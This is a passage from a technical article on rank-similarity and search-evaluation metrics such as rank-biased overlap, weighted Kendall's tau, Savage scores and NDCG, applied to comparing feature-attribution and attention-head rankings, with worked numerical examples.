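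A large $p$ also narrows the range of scores for short lists. With ten items and $p$ = 0.9, the final $p^n$ term adds 0.349 to every score, and even the exact reverse of the true order scores 0.512. With the seven COMPAS features, the term adds 0.478. An RBO of about 0.5 can therefore mean that one list completely reverses the other, and random orderings also score well above zero.

### When only the top of each list is known

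Researchers often store only the top $k$ items of each list. The overlap at greater depths is then unknown, but it has limits. Let $S$ be the part of the sum down to depth $k$. For two lists of equal length,

$$\text{RBO}_{\min} = S + \frac{1-p}{p}\,X_k\left[\ln\frac{1}{1-p} - \sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{p^j}{j}\right], \qquad \text{RBO}_{\text{ext}} = S + p^k O_k ,$$

$$\text{RBO}_{\max} = S + \frac{1-p}{p}\sum_{d=k+1}^{f}\frac{2(d-k)+X_k}{d}\,p^d + p^f , \qquad f = 2k - X_k .$$

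The lower bound assumes that no further items match. The upper bound assumes that each list continues with the items that so far appear only in the other, which adds two matches per depth, and that the lists are identical once those items run out. The extrapolated value, which papers normally report as "RBO", assumes that the overlap at depth $k$ continues forever.

Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *How do Ties Affect the Uncertainty in Rank-Biased Overlap?*, give an example with the lists f, a, d, c, b, g and a, f, d, g, c, e. The lists share five of their six items, and at $p$ = 0.8 their rank-biased overlap is between 0.619 and 0.747, with an extrapolated value of 0.703.

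The bounds show whether a stored list is long enough for the chosen $p$. Suppose a researcher kept only the top three items from methods A and B. At $p$ = 0.5, method A's RBO is between 0.954 and 1, and method B's is between 0 and 0.088, so method A is certainly better. At $p$ = 0.9, the ranges are 0.523 to 1 for method A and 0 to 0.679 for method B. These ranges overlap, so three items aren't enough to tell which method is better. The extrapolated values, 1 for method A and 0 for method B, don't show this uncertainty. The full lists score 0.886 for method A and 0.679 for method B, which equals method B's upper bound.

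Published RBO scores aren't always comparable, because papers and programs finish the sum differently. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, stops at depth $k$ and adds nothing for deeper ranks. With its setting of $p$ = 0.8, two identical lists of five items would score only 0.672. The *rbstar* software, which Moffat, Mackenzie and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Flexible Resource for Top-Weighted Comparisons Between Sets and Rankings*, returns the lower and upper bounds. For method A's complete list at $p$ = 0.9, the bare sum is 0.538, the lower bound 0.742 and the extrapolated value 0.886. The gap between methods A and B is 0.207 in all three cases, so the choice doesn't affect a comparison within one study, but it makes comparing RBO scores from different papers risky.

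All of these measures also treat items as unrelated. If two features carry the same information and two methods each pick a different one, the measures count this as a mismatch.

### Ties and zeros

Many attribution methods give most items a score of exactly zero. A sparse linear model, for instance, drops all but a few features. *Consensus of state of the art mortality prediction models* (2023) compared feature importance lists in which many features had zero importance and were therefore in random order. It used RBO rather than Kendall's tau partly because RBO gives the tail less weight. This helps only if the zeros start far enough down the list. If only three items have non-zero scores, the random order begins in fourth place.

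Sorting software has to put tied items in some order. If it breaks ties by item number, it puts them in the same order in both lists, and the lists look more similar than they are. Breaking ties at random avoids this bias but adds noise. Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, set out three ways to calculate the overlap without breaking ties:

- The w-variant, which comes from Webber and colleagues, treats tied items as truly equal. As soon as the depth reaches a tied group, the whole group counts as included. The overlap is twice the number of shared items, divided by the total number of included items in the two lists.
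- The a-variant treats the order as unknown and averages over all possible orders. If a tied group fills places $t$ to $b$, each of its items is in the top $d$ with probability $c = (d-t+1)/(b-t+1)$ for any $d$ between $t$ and $b$. The overlap is the sum of the products of the two lists' $c$ values, divided by $d$.
- The b-variant has the same numerator but divides by $\sqrt{\sum c_1^2}\,\sqrt{\sum c_2^2}$, where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the values in the two lists. This corrects for the information lost to ties, so a list always scores 1 against itself.

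Suppose that two sparse methods score the same ten items. One gives a positive score only to item 1 and the other only to item 2. At depth 1 the overlap is 0. At depth 2, the w-variant includes all ten items in both lists, so the overlap is already 1. In the a-variant, each tied item has a one-in-nine chance of being in second place. Items 1 and 2 each contribute 1/9 and the other eight contribute 1/81 each, so the overlap is 0.321/2 = 0.160. The b-variant divides by 1.111 instead of 2 and gets 0.289. At $p$ = 0.9, the final scores are:

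| The two methods' only non-zero item | w-variant | a-variant | b-variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same item | 1.000 | 0.802 | 1.000 |
| Different items | 0.900 | 0.635 | 0.774 |

Breaking ties by item number also gives 0.900 for the second row, and other ways of breaking them give anything from 0.512 to 0.900.

Corsi and Urbano recommend the w-variant when tied items really are equal and the a- or b-variant when their order is unknown. Statisticians traditionally use the a-version of a coefficient to compare a ranking with a reference and the b-version to measure agreement between methods. Yet none of the three variants gives a sensible answer for the second row of the table. Each method gives only one item a non-zero score, the two items differ, and the variants' scores come entirely from items that both methods place at or near the bottom. For sparse attributions, it may be better to cut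 each list after its last non-zero score, since RBO accepts short lists and lists of different lengths. The extrapolated value is then 1 if the methods pick the same item and 0 if they pick different ones. When the items differ, the bounds are 0 and 0.9, which are appropriately wide because two one-item lists provide little information.

Corsi and Urbano measured how much the treatment of ties changes RBO in 9,256 pairs of TREC search-result rankings with ties. The score changed by more than 0.01 in about 12% of the pairs and by more than 0.1 in about 4%. In simulated lists with an average of 54% of items tied, which are probably closer to sparse attributions, it changed by more than 0.01 in about 70% of pairs.

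Their follow-up paper finds the orders of tied items that produce the lowest and highest possible RBO. For simulated lists with more than 60% of items tied, the gap between the two averaged 0.27 at $p$ = 0.9, while the uncertainty from unseen items averaged 0.02. The gap widened to 0.35 at $p$ = 0.8, because a smaller $p$ puts more weight on the top places, where ties affect RBO the most.

Corsi and Urbano also show how the treatment of ties could change a decision. They compared a search system with a faster version of itself on 50 queries, and supposed that a developer would accept the faster one if RBO stayed above 0.99. When they averaged RBO over the possible orders of tied items and used the lower bound for unseen items, 44 queries passed. With the least favourable order of tied items, only 37 passed.

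## How can a rank correlation be weighted towards the top?

A top-weighted correlation is a version of Kendall's tau or Spearman's rho in which items near the top have more influence. Identical lists still score 1, and reversed lists still score below zero. The versions differ enough in how heavily they weight the top that the choice of version changes which method scores higher in the ten-item example.

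### AP correlation

AP stands for average precision, a measure of search quality that rewards a search engine for putting relevant documents near the top. Yilmaz and colleagues start from a reading of average precision as a random experiment, and adapt the experiment to two rankings:

1. Pick any item except the first from the list under evaluation.
2. Pick another item from those above it.
3. Check whether the reference ranking puts the two items in the same order.

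Kendall's tau comes from the same experiment with both items picked from the whole list. In each case the coefficient is twice the probability of a match, minus 1. If $C(i)$ is the number of items above position $i$ that are correctly ordered relative to the item at $i$, then

$$\tau_{\text{AP}} = \frac{2}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n}\frac{C(i)}{i-1} - 1 .$$

For methods A and B, the fractions $C(i)/(i-1)$ are:

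| Position | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.665 |
| Method B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.739 |

AP correlation is therefore 0.330 for method A and 0.478 for method B. The gap is much smaller than with tau (0.067 and 0.600), but method B still scores higher even though its first three picks are all negligible.

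This is because every position below the first has an equal share of the average. A mistake between positions 1 and 2 lowers the correlation nine times as much as one between positions 1 and 10, but position 10 as a whole counts as much as position 2. Method B gets the full score for its last four positions, which make up four-ninths of the average. If method A shuffled its tail instead of reversing it, its expected AP correlation would be 0.665, well above method B's, but method B would still have the higher tau.

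When errors are spread evenly, AP correlation and tau have the same expected value. If each pair is in the right order with probability $p$, wherever it is in the list, then each fraction has an expected value of $p$ and both coefficients have an expected value of $2p - 1$. AP correlation is lower than tau when errors are more common towards the top, and higher when they are less common there. In the TREC 8 ranking from depth-1 judgments, tau was 0.733 and AP correlation was 0.609. When Yilmaz and colleagues reversed both lists, AP correlation rose to 0.760.

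### Which list sets the positions?

AP correlation is asymmetric because it takes positions from the list under evaluation and uses the reference only to check the order. Urbano and Marrero (2017), in *The Treatment of Ties in AP Correlation*, use a true order of A, B, C, D, E, F and an estimated order of C, A, B, D, F, E. The AP correlation is 0.32, and would be 0.52 if the lists swapped roles. When comparing two methods, neither of which is a reference, Yilmaz and colleagues recommend averaging the two directions, which gives 0.42 here.

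The asymmetry is awkward for attribution because AP correlation penalises false alarms at the top more than important items that a method misses. A negligible item ranked first lowers the fraction at every position below it, while the most important item ranked last lowers the fraction only at the last position. With ten items, moving item 10 to first place gives an AP correlation of 0.371, and moving item 1 to last place gives 0.778. Yet someone who tests the top three items would find a larger total effect with the lower-scoring ranking, 18.1 compared with 14.7.

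### Vigna's weighted tau

Vigna gives each pair a weight that depends on the positions of both items, $r_i$ and $r_j$:

$$\tau_w = \frac{\sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\,s_{ij}\,t_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\,s_{ij}^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\,t_{ij}^2}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{1}{r_i} + \frac{1}{r_j} .$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is 1 if the first list puts item $i$ above item $j$, −1 if it puts $i$ below $j$, and 0 if the two are tied. The second list determines $t_{ij}$ in the same way. Without ties, the formula reduces to 1 minus twice the discordant pairs' share of the total weight.

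In the ten-item example, the total weight is 9 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10) = 26.36. Method A's 21 discordant pairs weigh 6.57, so its score is 1 − 2 × 6.57/26.36 = 0.501. Method B has only nine discordant pairs, but they weigh 7.35, so its score is 0.442. Method A therefore has a slightly higher weighted tau.

Vigna adds the two items' weights because multiplying them would give almost no penalty to a swap between the first and last items. The 1/$r$ weight is a compromise between slower and faster decay. Vigna also tried weights that fall logarithmically, and on the Wikipedia data these gave almost the same correlations as plain tau. With weights of 1/$r^2$, the tail had almost no influence, and the correlations between incoming links and the three other sensible centrality measures all rounded to 1.00. With 1/$r$, the correlations among those four measures ranged from 0.90 to 0.98, so some differences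 were still visible.

Ties were one of the main reasons for the new coefficient. On Wikipedia, 99.95% of pages have the same number of incoming links as some other page. Breaking ties at random can be badly misleading. In Vigna's example, two lists have the same half of their items tied at the top and the other half tied at the bottom, yet they correlate at only about 0.5 after random tie-breaking. In the formula above, a tied pair adds nothing to the numerator and drops out of that list's sum in the denominator, as in tau-b, so two lists with the same order and the same ties score 1.

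The formula also requires a position for each item, which usually differs between the two lists. If one list is a reference, its positions are the natural choice. Otherwise, Vigna calculates the coefficient once with each list's positions, breaking ties in one list by the order in the other, and averages the two results. The Python library SciPy does this by default. In a five-item example from its documentation, the coefficient is −0.416 with one list's positions and −0.718 with the other's, for an average of −0.567.

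Averaging treats missed items and false alarms alike, but it weakens the penalty for missing an important item:

| Single error in a list of ten | Tau | AP correlation | Weighted tau, reference positions | Weighted tau, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 moved to last place | 0.600 | 0.778 | 0.171 | 0.444 |
| Item 10 moved to first place | 0.600 | 0.371 | 0.717 | 0.444 |

A researcher with measured effects can avoid the averaging in SciPy by entering the reference scores first and setting the `rank` option to `None`.

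### A sign error that reverses the weights

SciPy's weighted tau treats larger numbers as more important. If a user enters positions (1 for the best item) or negated scores, the bottom of the list gets the largest weights. In the ten-item example, this changes method A's weighted tau from 0.501 to −0.180 and method B's from 0.442 to 0.808.

This may have happened in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, 2026), which compared a general-purpose Llama model with a version fine-tuned on medical text. Keng and Sun ranked 1,056 attention heads and MLP blocks in each model by how accurately each component's own contribution to the output answered questions about medical terms. When the task was to choose a term's definition, the two models' top-five lists shared four components, and weighted tau was 0.72. When the task was to decide whether a term was jargon, the top-five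 lists shared no components, yet weighted tau was 0.59, which Keng and Sun call "still substantial".

Their appendix says they negated the accuracies because SciPy ranks inputs in ascending order by default, but according to SciPy's documentation the default is descending. If the code matches the appendix, the two scores mostly measure agreement about the least accurate components, so they are poor evidence that the models share their most accurate ones.

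Even with the right sign, two lists with different top fives could score 0.59. In a list of 1,056 items, pairs that include one of the top five carry only 31% of the weight, so agreement further down can produce a fairly high score. The top-k overlap is worth reporting as well, as Keng and Sun effectively do by printing both top-five lists.

### Savage scores

Spearman's rho has a top-weighted counterpart too. Iman and Conover proposed in 1987 to replace each rank with a Savage score and then calculate an ordinary correlation. The Savage score of the item at position $i$ is

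$$S_i = \sum_{j=i}^{n}\frac{1}{j} .$$

With ten items, the scores are 2.93, 1.93, 1.43, 1.10, 0.85, 0.65, 0.48, 0.34, 0.21 and 0.10. The step from first to second place is 1, but the step from ninth to tenth is only 0.11, so moving an item one place near the top changes its score far more than moving one near the bottom. The scores are also the average values of $n$ random draws from an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, sorted from largest to smallest. They suit a list with a few large effects and many small ones.

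Savage scores always add up to $n$, which simplifies the correlation. The documentation of WaveMetrics, a maker of data-analysis software, gives it as

$$r_{\text{TD}} = \frac{\sum_i S_{iA}\,S_{iB} - n}{n - S_1} ,$$

where $S_{iA}$ and $S_{iB}$ are item $i$'s Savage scores in the two lists. The subscript TD stands for "top-down". Against the true order, method A scores 0.789 and method B 0.272, the opposite of the verdict from Spearman's rho.

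A drawback is that reversed lists don't score −1. With ten items the minimum is −0.78, and it approaches −0.64 as the list gets longer. A moderately negative value can therefore mean a complete reversal.

Savage scores are known in sensitivity analysis, which measures how much each input contributes to the uncertainty of a model's output. Puy, Becker and colleagues (2020), in *A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis*, compared eight formulas for estimating one measure of that contribution. They recommend Savage scores or a similar measure when only the top ranks matter, because errors among low-ranked inputs may then have no practical importance. Sensitivity analysis is nearly the same problem as feature attribution, but with a simulation model in place of a neural network.

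### Counting the size of the differences

All the coefficients so far use only the order of the items. In the ten-item example, swapping items 9 and 10 changes nothing of importance, because their effects differ by 0.1. Gao and Oard, in *A Head-Weighted Gap-Sensitive Correlation Coefficient*, modify AP correlation so that such errors cost less. Let $g_{ji}$ be the absolute difference between the reference scores of the items at positions $j$ and $i$. Their coefficient, tau-GAP, is

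$$\tau_{\text{GAP}} = \frac{2}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n}\frac{\sum_{j<i} c_{ji}\,g_{ji}}{\sum_{j<i} g_{ji}} - 1 ,$$

where $c_{ji}$ is 1 if the pair is in the right order and 0 otherwise. If all the differences are equal, tau-GAP is the same as AP correlation.

Tau-GAP is 0.948 for method A and 0.412 for method B. At position 10, for example, method A ranks item 4 below six items that should be below it. AP correlation gives this position 3/9 = 0.33. The differences in the six wrong pairs total only 2.1, compared with 21.9 for the three correct pairs, so tau-GAP gives the position 21.9/24 = 0.91.

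Gao and Oard tested tau-GAP on 61 search systems from TREC 5. They swapped five random pairs of systems in each of 50 trials and averaged the results. When the swapped systems differed significantly in quality, AP correlation was 0.68 and tau-GAP was 0.65. When they didn't, AP correlation was 0.92 and tau-GAP was 0.97. Both differences from AP correlation are in the right direction but small.

For attribution, tau-GAP should help most when the tail consists of near-zero effects whose order is mostly noise. It needs a reference with meaningful score differences, so it is better suited to comparisons against measured effects of removing items than to comparisons between two attribution methods. Gao and Oard also note that it weights a difference of 0.2 twice as heavily as a difference of 0.1. It penalizes missed items as lightly as AP correlation does, and moving item 1 to last place still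 gives 0.778.

### Top-weighted is a matter of degree

| Coefficient | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau | 0.067 | 0.600 |
| AP correlation | 0.330 | 0.478 |
| Weighted tau with 1/$r$ | 0.501 | 0.442 |
| Savage correlation | 0.789 | 0.272 |
| Weighted tau with 1/$r^2$ | 0.838 | 0.358 |
| Tau-GAP | 0.948 | 0.412 |

If a paper reports "a top-weighted correlation" without naming it, the term could refer to any of the measures in the last five rows, and one of them leads to the opposite conclusion from the other four.

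The differences grow with the length of the list. The next table shows how much of the total weight falls on pairs that include at least one head item:

| List | Head | Kendall's tau | AP correlation | Weighted tau with 1/$r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 COMPAS features | 3 | 71% | 81% | 85% |
| 144 attention heads | 10 | 13.5% | 25% | 56% |
| 1,000 items | 10 | 2.0% | 5.6% | 40% |
| 5 million training sentences | 10 | 0.0004% | 0.003% | 18% |

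The choice hardly matters for the seven features. In a ranking of millions of training sentences, the top ten have almost as little effect on AP correlation as on tau.

A harder test compares two of the invented methods for ranking 1,000 items. The useful method ranks the top ten perfectly and shuffles the rest, while the useless one moves the top ten to the last ten places.

| Coefficient | Perfect top ten, shuffled tail (average) | Top ten moved to the end |
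|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau | 0.020 | 0.960 |
| AP correlation | 0.056 | 0.980 |
| Savage correlation | 0.218 | 0.827 |
| Weighted tau, averaged | 0.397 | 0.595 |
| Weighted tau, reference positions | 0.397 | 0.212 |

Of the rank correlations, only weighted tau with the reference's positions scores the useful method higher than the useless one. AP correlation gives the useless method an even higher score than tau does. Top-10 overlap uses no weights and also favors the useful method, scoring it 1 and the useless one 0.

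Lombardo (2025), in *Standardization of Weighted Ranking Correlation Coefficients*, shows a similar range of weighting strengths on real data by moving one film from one end of a ranking of 1,382 films to the other. Kendall's tau stayed at 0.997, while a weighted version based on 1/$r$ fell to 0.755 and one based on 1/$(r+1)^2$ fell to 0.266. Lombardo's weights combine both lists' positions before multiplying, so the coefficient no longer averages zero over random orderings unless it is standardized.

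### Ties in AP correlation

AP correlation originally assumed that neither list had ties. Urbano and Marrero extended it to lists with ties, with one version for comparing a list against a reference and another for measuring agreement between two lists when neither is the reference. Statisticians already make this distinction for tau.

Their accuracy version compares a method that has ties with an untied reference by averaging AP correlation over every possible order of the tied items. In their six-item example, tying B, D and F gives six possible orders, with scores from 0.087 to 0.32 and an average of 0.209. Ties near the top lower the score more than ties near the bottom. In one of their illustrations, AP correlation was 0.883 without ties, 0.873 with ties at the bottom and 0.788 with ties at the top, while the ties at the top lowered tau only from 0.891 to 0.866. A sparse version of method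 A that ranked items 1 to 3 correctly and gave the other seven a score of zero would get 0.665, twice the original method A's result.

Urbano and Marrero's agreement version is for two lists that may both have ties. It compares each item only with those above its tied group, taking positions from each list in turn and averaging the two results. They intend a tied pair to count neither for nor against agreement, but the formula doesn't fully achieve this. When positions come from one list, a pair tied only in the other adds nothing to the count of correct pairs but still counts in the divisor, so it lowers the score as much as a pair in the wrong order.

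This matters a lot for sparse attributions. Suppose one method gives a non-zero score only to item 1 and another only to item 2. The two methods put only one of the 45 pairs in opposite orders, but the agreement version gives −1, the score for a complete reversal. Vigna's weighted tau gives −0.17, which is more sensible. DagsHub's *ranking stability*, a Python module that also calculates RBO, uses the same rule as Urbano and Marrero's formula, so its results may be misleading when many scores are zero.

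### Are the weights arbitrary?

Yilmaz and colleagues object that earlier weighted versions of tau require users to choose arbitrary weights in advance, and that good weights are hard to define. AP correlation avoids this because its weights come from a random experiment.

But the choice of experiment is arbitrary. One could instead pick any item except the last and then another from those below it. This experiment is equally simple to interpret, but it produces a bottom-weighted coefficient, which is −0.333 for method A and 0.747 for method B. A probabilistic interpretation makes a coefficient easier to understand, but it doesn't show that the weights match what a user needs.

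Equal weights are also a choice. With 1,000 items, 98% of the weight in Kendall's tau falls on pairs with neither item in the top ten, and few people who want to test ten items would choose that deliberately. Vigna concedes that weighted tau has "obvious elements of arbitrariness" but argues that several earlier proposals converge on weights like 1/$r$. AP correlation and Savage scores do both use reciprocals of positions, but this supports the choice less than it seems to, because AP correlation and weighted tau put very different amounts of weight on the top ranks. Weights are easier to defend if they are based on the number of items the user will act on and chosen before seeing which method scores best with them.

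### Weighted correlations or overlap?

Weighted correlations can show that two methods tend to rank items in opposite orders, which is useful when a sign error or a difference in definitions may have reversed one list. AP correlation and weighted tau are both −1 if one list is the exact reverse of the other, whereas RBO is never negative.

These coefficients require both lists to contain the same items, so researchers who store only the top ten from each method can't calculate them properly. Yilmaz and colleagues suggest using only the items the lists share, but this discards the most important disagreement. Two top-ten lists with only two items in common would get a perfect AP correlation if those two were in the same order, although their top-10 overlap is 0.2.

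Vigna suggests another way to limit weighted tau to the top $k$, which is to give every item below position $k$ a weight of zero. A pair with one item in the top $k$ then gets only that item's weight, and a pair with none doesn't count. This still requires scores for all the items, but the order within the tail no longer affects the result. For the 1,000-item list whose top ten moved to the end, the version that uses the reference's positions would fall from 0.212 to −0.98, close to the score for a complete reversal. Vigna left analyzing this variant to future work.

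## How do search-engine metrics score a method against known importance?

Evaluators score a search engine by how much relevant material it puts near the top of its results. The same metrics can score an attribution method if we treat the items it ranks as documents and each item's measured importance as its relevance. Most of these metrics only use whether an item is important, but normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) can also use how important it is.

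Overlap measures and rank correlations can compare any two lists, but search metrics such as NDCG require known relevance for the items. *A Family of Rank Similarity Measures based on Maximized Effectiveness Difference* (2014) adapts NDCG to lists without known relevance by finding the largest difference that any set of relevance judgments could produce between two lists' scores. The result shows how similar the lists are, but not which is better.

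When exact importance takes too much computation to calculate, a long run of an estimator can serve as the reference. *RankingSHAP* (Heuss, de Rijke and Anand, 2024) used 65,536 samples to estimate the Shapley importance of the features in a ranking model. A method can score well against this reference by estimating Shapley values accurately, even if Shapley values aren't what the user needs.

Measured effects can be wrong too. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compares two ways of switching off an attention head. One zeroes the head's output before the model mixes the heads together. The other zeroes part of the attention layer's output after the mixing, so it doesn't isolate a single head. The two sets of effects had a correlation of 0.057 and no top-five heads in common, so a method that picked the top five from one set would have missed all five from the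 other.

### Metrics for items that are important or not

Let $m$ be the number of important items, and let $\text{rel}_i$ be 1 if the item in position $i$ of the method's list is important and 0 otherwise. Then

$$P@k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\text{rel}_i, \qquad R@k = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\text{rel}_i, \qquad \text{RR} = \frac{1}{\text{position of the first important item}},$$

$$\text{AP} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{rel}_i\,P@i, \qquad \text{RBP} = (1-p)\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{rel}_i\,p^{\,i-1} .$$

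These are precision at $k$, recall at $k$, reciprocal rank, average precision and rank-biased precision. If items 1 to 3 are the important ones in the ten-item example, the scores are:

| Metric | Assumed user | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision at 3 | Tests three items and wants few wasted tests | 1 | 0 |
| Recall at 3 | Tests three items and wants to miss nothing important | 1 | 0 |
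| Reciprocal rank | Stops at the first important item | 1 | 0.25 |
| Average precision | Stops at an important item chosen at random | 1 | 0.383 |
| Rank-biased precision, $p$ = 0.8 | Continues after each item with probability 0.8 | 0.488 | 0.250 |

For a single prompt, precision and recall at $k$ always rank methods in the same order. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) shows that a total penalty, with a fixed amount for each wasted test and each missed item, also gives that order. But averages over prompts can disagree when the number of important items, $m$, varies. Suppose two heads are important on one prompt and 20 on another. A method whose top ten includes 2 important heads on the first prompt and 5 on the second has a mean precision of 0.35 and a mean recall of 0.625. A method that finds 1 and 10 has a higher mean precision, 0.55, but a lower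 mean recall, 0.5.

Moffat and Zobel (2008) argue in *Rank-biased precision for measurement of retrieval effectiveness* that recall is a poor measure of satisfaction because people using a search engine can't tell what they have missed. They make the same objection to average precision, which is derived from recall. The objection is weaker in attribution research, because someone who wants to find every head involved in a task has good reason to care about the ones a method misses.

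Their alternative, rank-biased precision, uses the same geometric weights as RBO but doesn't divide by $m$. The maximum score therefore depends on how many items are important, so method A scores only 0.488 even though its first three picks are perfect. This doesn't matter when comparing two methods on the same prompts, but it makes scores from different datasets hard to compare.

### Which items count as important?

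The cut-off between important and unimportant items can change which method scores higher. In the ten-item example, the drop in effect from 6 to 0.7 makes three the obvious number of important items. If a researcher instead counted every item with an effect of at least 0.5 as important, there would be six, and average precision would be 0.776 for method A and 1 for method B.

The simplest rule is to count the true top $k$ as important, which makes precision and recall at $k$ both equal to top-$k$ overlap. But it labels $k$ items important even on a prompt where nothing matters. *The Answer Is Not the State* (2026) instead counts the fewest top items that together hold at least 80% of the total effect. In the ten-item example, this selects items 1 to 3, since the first two hold only 67%.

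Researchers can also use a statistical test to decide which components count as important. Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, studied sentences whose correct translation depends on earlier context. They forced one attention head at a time to put 99% of the attention from one kind of word, such as an ambiguous pronoun, on another, such as the noun it refers to. They counted a head as important for that relation if accuracy rose by more than the 99% confidence interval for the unmodified model.

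Maka and colleagues then tested how well gradients could find these head-relation pairs without running every experiment. The average precision of their proposed version was between 0.45 and 0.68 in seven settings. In one setting it was only 0.48, yet all the important pairs were in the top 1% of the list. For a researcher who can test the top 1%, recall at that depth is enough, and average precision understates how useful the method is. In their larger analysis, they tested the top 3% for most tasks and reduced the computation by more than 96%.

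Selecting heads for their large measured effects also favors heads whose measurements were inflated by chance. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* guards against this by choosing five heads on one set of examples and measuring their effects on another. Their mean effect was larger than that of random heads and of heads from the same layers ($p$ = 0.001 for each comparison). This is evidence that the five heads matter as a group, though not necessarily that each one does.

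Researchers sometimes know in advance which training examples are relevant. For example, the software library *Bergson* (2026) reports recall at $k$ and mean reciprocal rank for finding training documents that logically imply a given fact.

### How NDCG uses the size of effects

NDCG doesn't need a cut-off between important and unimportant items. Each item has a gain $g$, which can simply be its true effect, and a discount reduces gains further down the list:

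$$\text{DCG}@k = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{g_i}{\log_2(i+1)}, \qquad \text{NDCG}@k = \frac{\text{DCG}@k}{\text{IDCG}@k} .$$

Here $g_i$ is the gain of the item that the method puts in position $i$, and IDCG, the ideal DCG, is the DCG of the true order. In the ten-item example, the weights and effects are:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
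| Weight | 1 | 0.631 | 0.500 | 0.431 | 0.387 | 0.356 | 0.333 | 0.315 | 0.301 | 0.289 |
| Effect, method A | 10 | 8 | 6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Effect, method B | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

DCG is 18.95 for method A, 11.18 for method B and 19.08 for the true order, so NDCG is 0.993 for method A and 0.586 for method B. At depth 3, NDCG is 1 for method A and 1.33/18.05 = 0.074 for method B. Method A's reversed tail lowers its full-depth NDCG by less than 0.01.

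If a method's only mistake is to swap items 3 and 4, whose effects are 6 and 0.7, its NDCG falls by 0.019. Swapping items 4 and 5, whose effects are 0.7 and 0.6, lowers it by only 0.0002. Measures that use only ranks barely distinguish the two mistakes. Kendall's tau falls by 0.044 in both cases, and AP correlation falls by 0.074 for the first swap and 0.056 for the second.

NDCG's weights fall slowly with rank. Position 10 has 29% of the weight of position 1, compared with 13% in rank-biased precision with $p$ = 0.8. The weights also have no finite sum, so without a cut-off they can't describe a user who stops at some depth with a fixed probability. In a list of 1,000 items, the first ten positions have 3.7% of the total weight. If ten of those items are equally important and the rest have no effect, a method that ranks those ten last still gets a full-list NDCG of 0.22.

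In the ten-item example, the reverse of the true order scores 0.439, so method B's 0.586 is worse than it looks. *Joint Upper & Lower Bound Normalization for IR Evaluation* (2022) argues for normalising with a lower bound as well as an upper one. A simpler precaution is to set $k$ to the number of items the user will test.

Zilberstein, Anagnostides and Sandholm (2026), in *Aligning Data-Driven Predictors with Allocation*, connect NDCG to a decision, in their case who should receive a donor heart. They imagine 100 patients with benefits of 1 to 100 and a model that ranks the worst patient first but the other 99 correctly. The model orders 98% of pairs correctly, but its NDCG@1 is 0.01, since the chosen patient gets 1% of the best possible benefit. For larger $k$, they consider a user who picks one of the top $k$ candidates at random, with probabilities proportional to the NDCG weights. That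 user gets on average at least

$$\frac{\text{NDCG}@k}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} 1/\log_2(i+1)}$$

of the best possible benefit. The guarantee requires benefits that are never negative, and it weakens quickly. At $k$ = 5, it is only about a third of NDCG.

Noise in the reference inflates the ideal DCG, because sorting moves items whose importance was overestimated toward the top. This makes NDCG too low on average, but it doesn't change the order of two methods scored against the same reference.

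### Problems with attribution scores as gains

Search metrics were designed for relevance grades such as 0, 1, 2 and 3, but attribution effects are real numbers, often negative and sometimes very uneven.

Negative effects can make NDCG meaningless. Suppose three items have effects of 3, 0 and −8. The true order has a DCG of 3 − 8/2 = −1, and the reverse order has −8 + 3/2 = −6.5. NDCG is therefore 1 for the best ranking and 6.5 for the worst. According to *The Impact of Negative Relevance Judgments on NDCG* (2020), widely used implementations avoid this by setting negative values to zero, which discards information. Among GPT-2's name-completion heads, 10.7 and 11.10 strongly favour the wrong name, and setting their values to zero would treat them as having no effect.

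Using absolute effects avoids the problem if the sign doesn't matter. If it does, the 2020 paper recommends rescaling DCG so that the worst possible order scores 0 and the best scores 1. The paper found rescaling more reliable and stable than zeroing, with no loss of statistical power.

Some evidence from search suggests that negative values are worth keeping. *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs* (2025) scores the passages a language model reads before answering a question and gives negative gains to those that distract it. Ignoring distraction lowered the metric's correlation with answer accuracy by 3.4% to 8%. Ignoring distraction and also reducing relevance to yes or no lowered it by up to 17%.

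**Exponential gains** exaggerate the largest effects and make the score depend on the units. Web search often uses a gain of $2^x - 1$, which turns grades of 0, 1, 2 and 3 into 0, 1, 3 and 7. In the ten-item example, this formula gives item 1 a gain of 1,023, or 76% of the total, although its share of the total effect is 37%. Method B's NDCG is 0.463 with the original effects. Dividing every effect by ten changes it to 0.566, and multiplying by ten changes it to 0.431. With linear gains it is 0.586 whatever the units.

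The choice of gain can change which of two methods scores higher. Suppose one method's only error is to swap items 1 and 2, while another puts item 1 first but items 2 and 3 last. With linear gains, the first method scores 0.961 and the second 0.810. With exponential gains, they score 0.767 and 0.920. Linear gains are the better default unless there is a reason to think an effect of 10 is a thousand times as valuable as an effect of 1.

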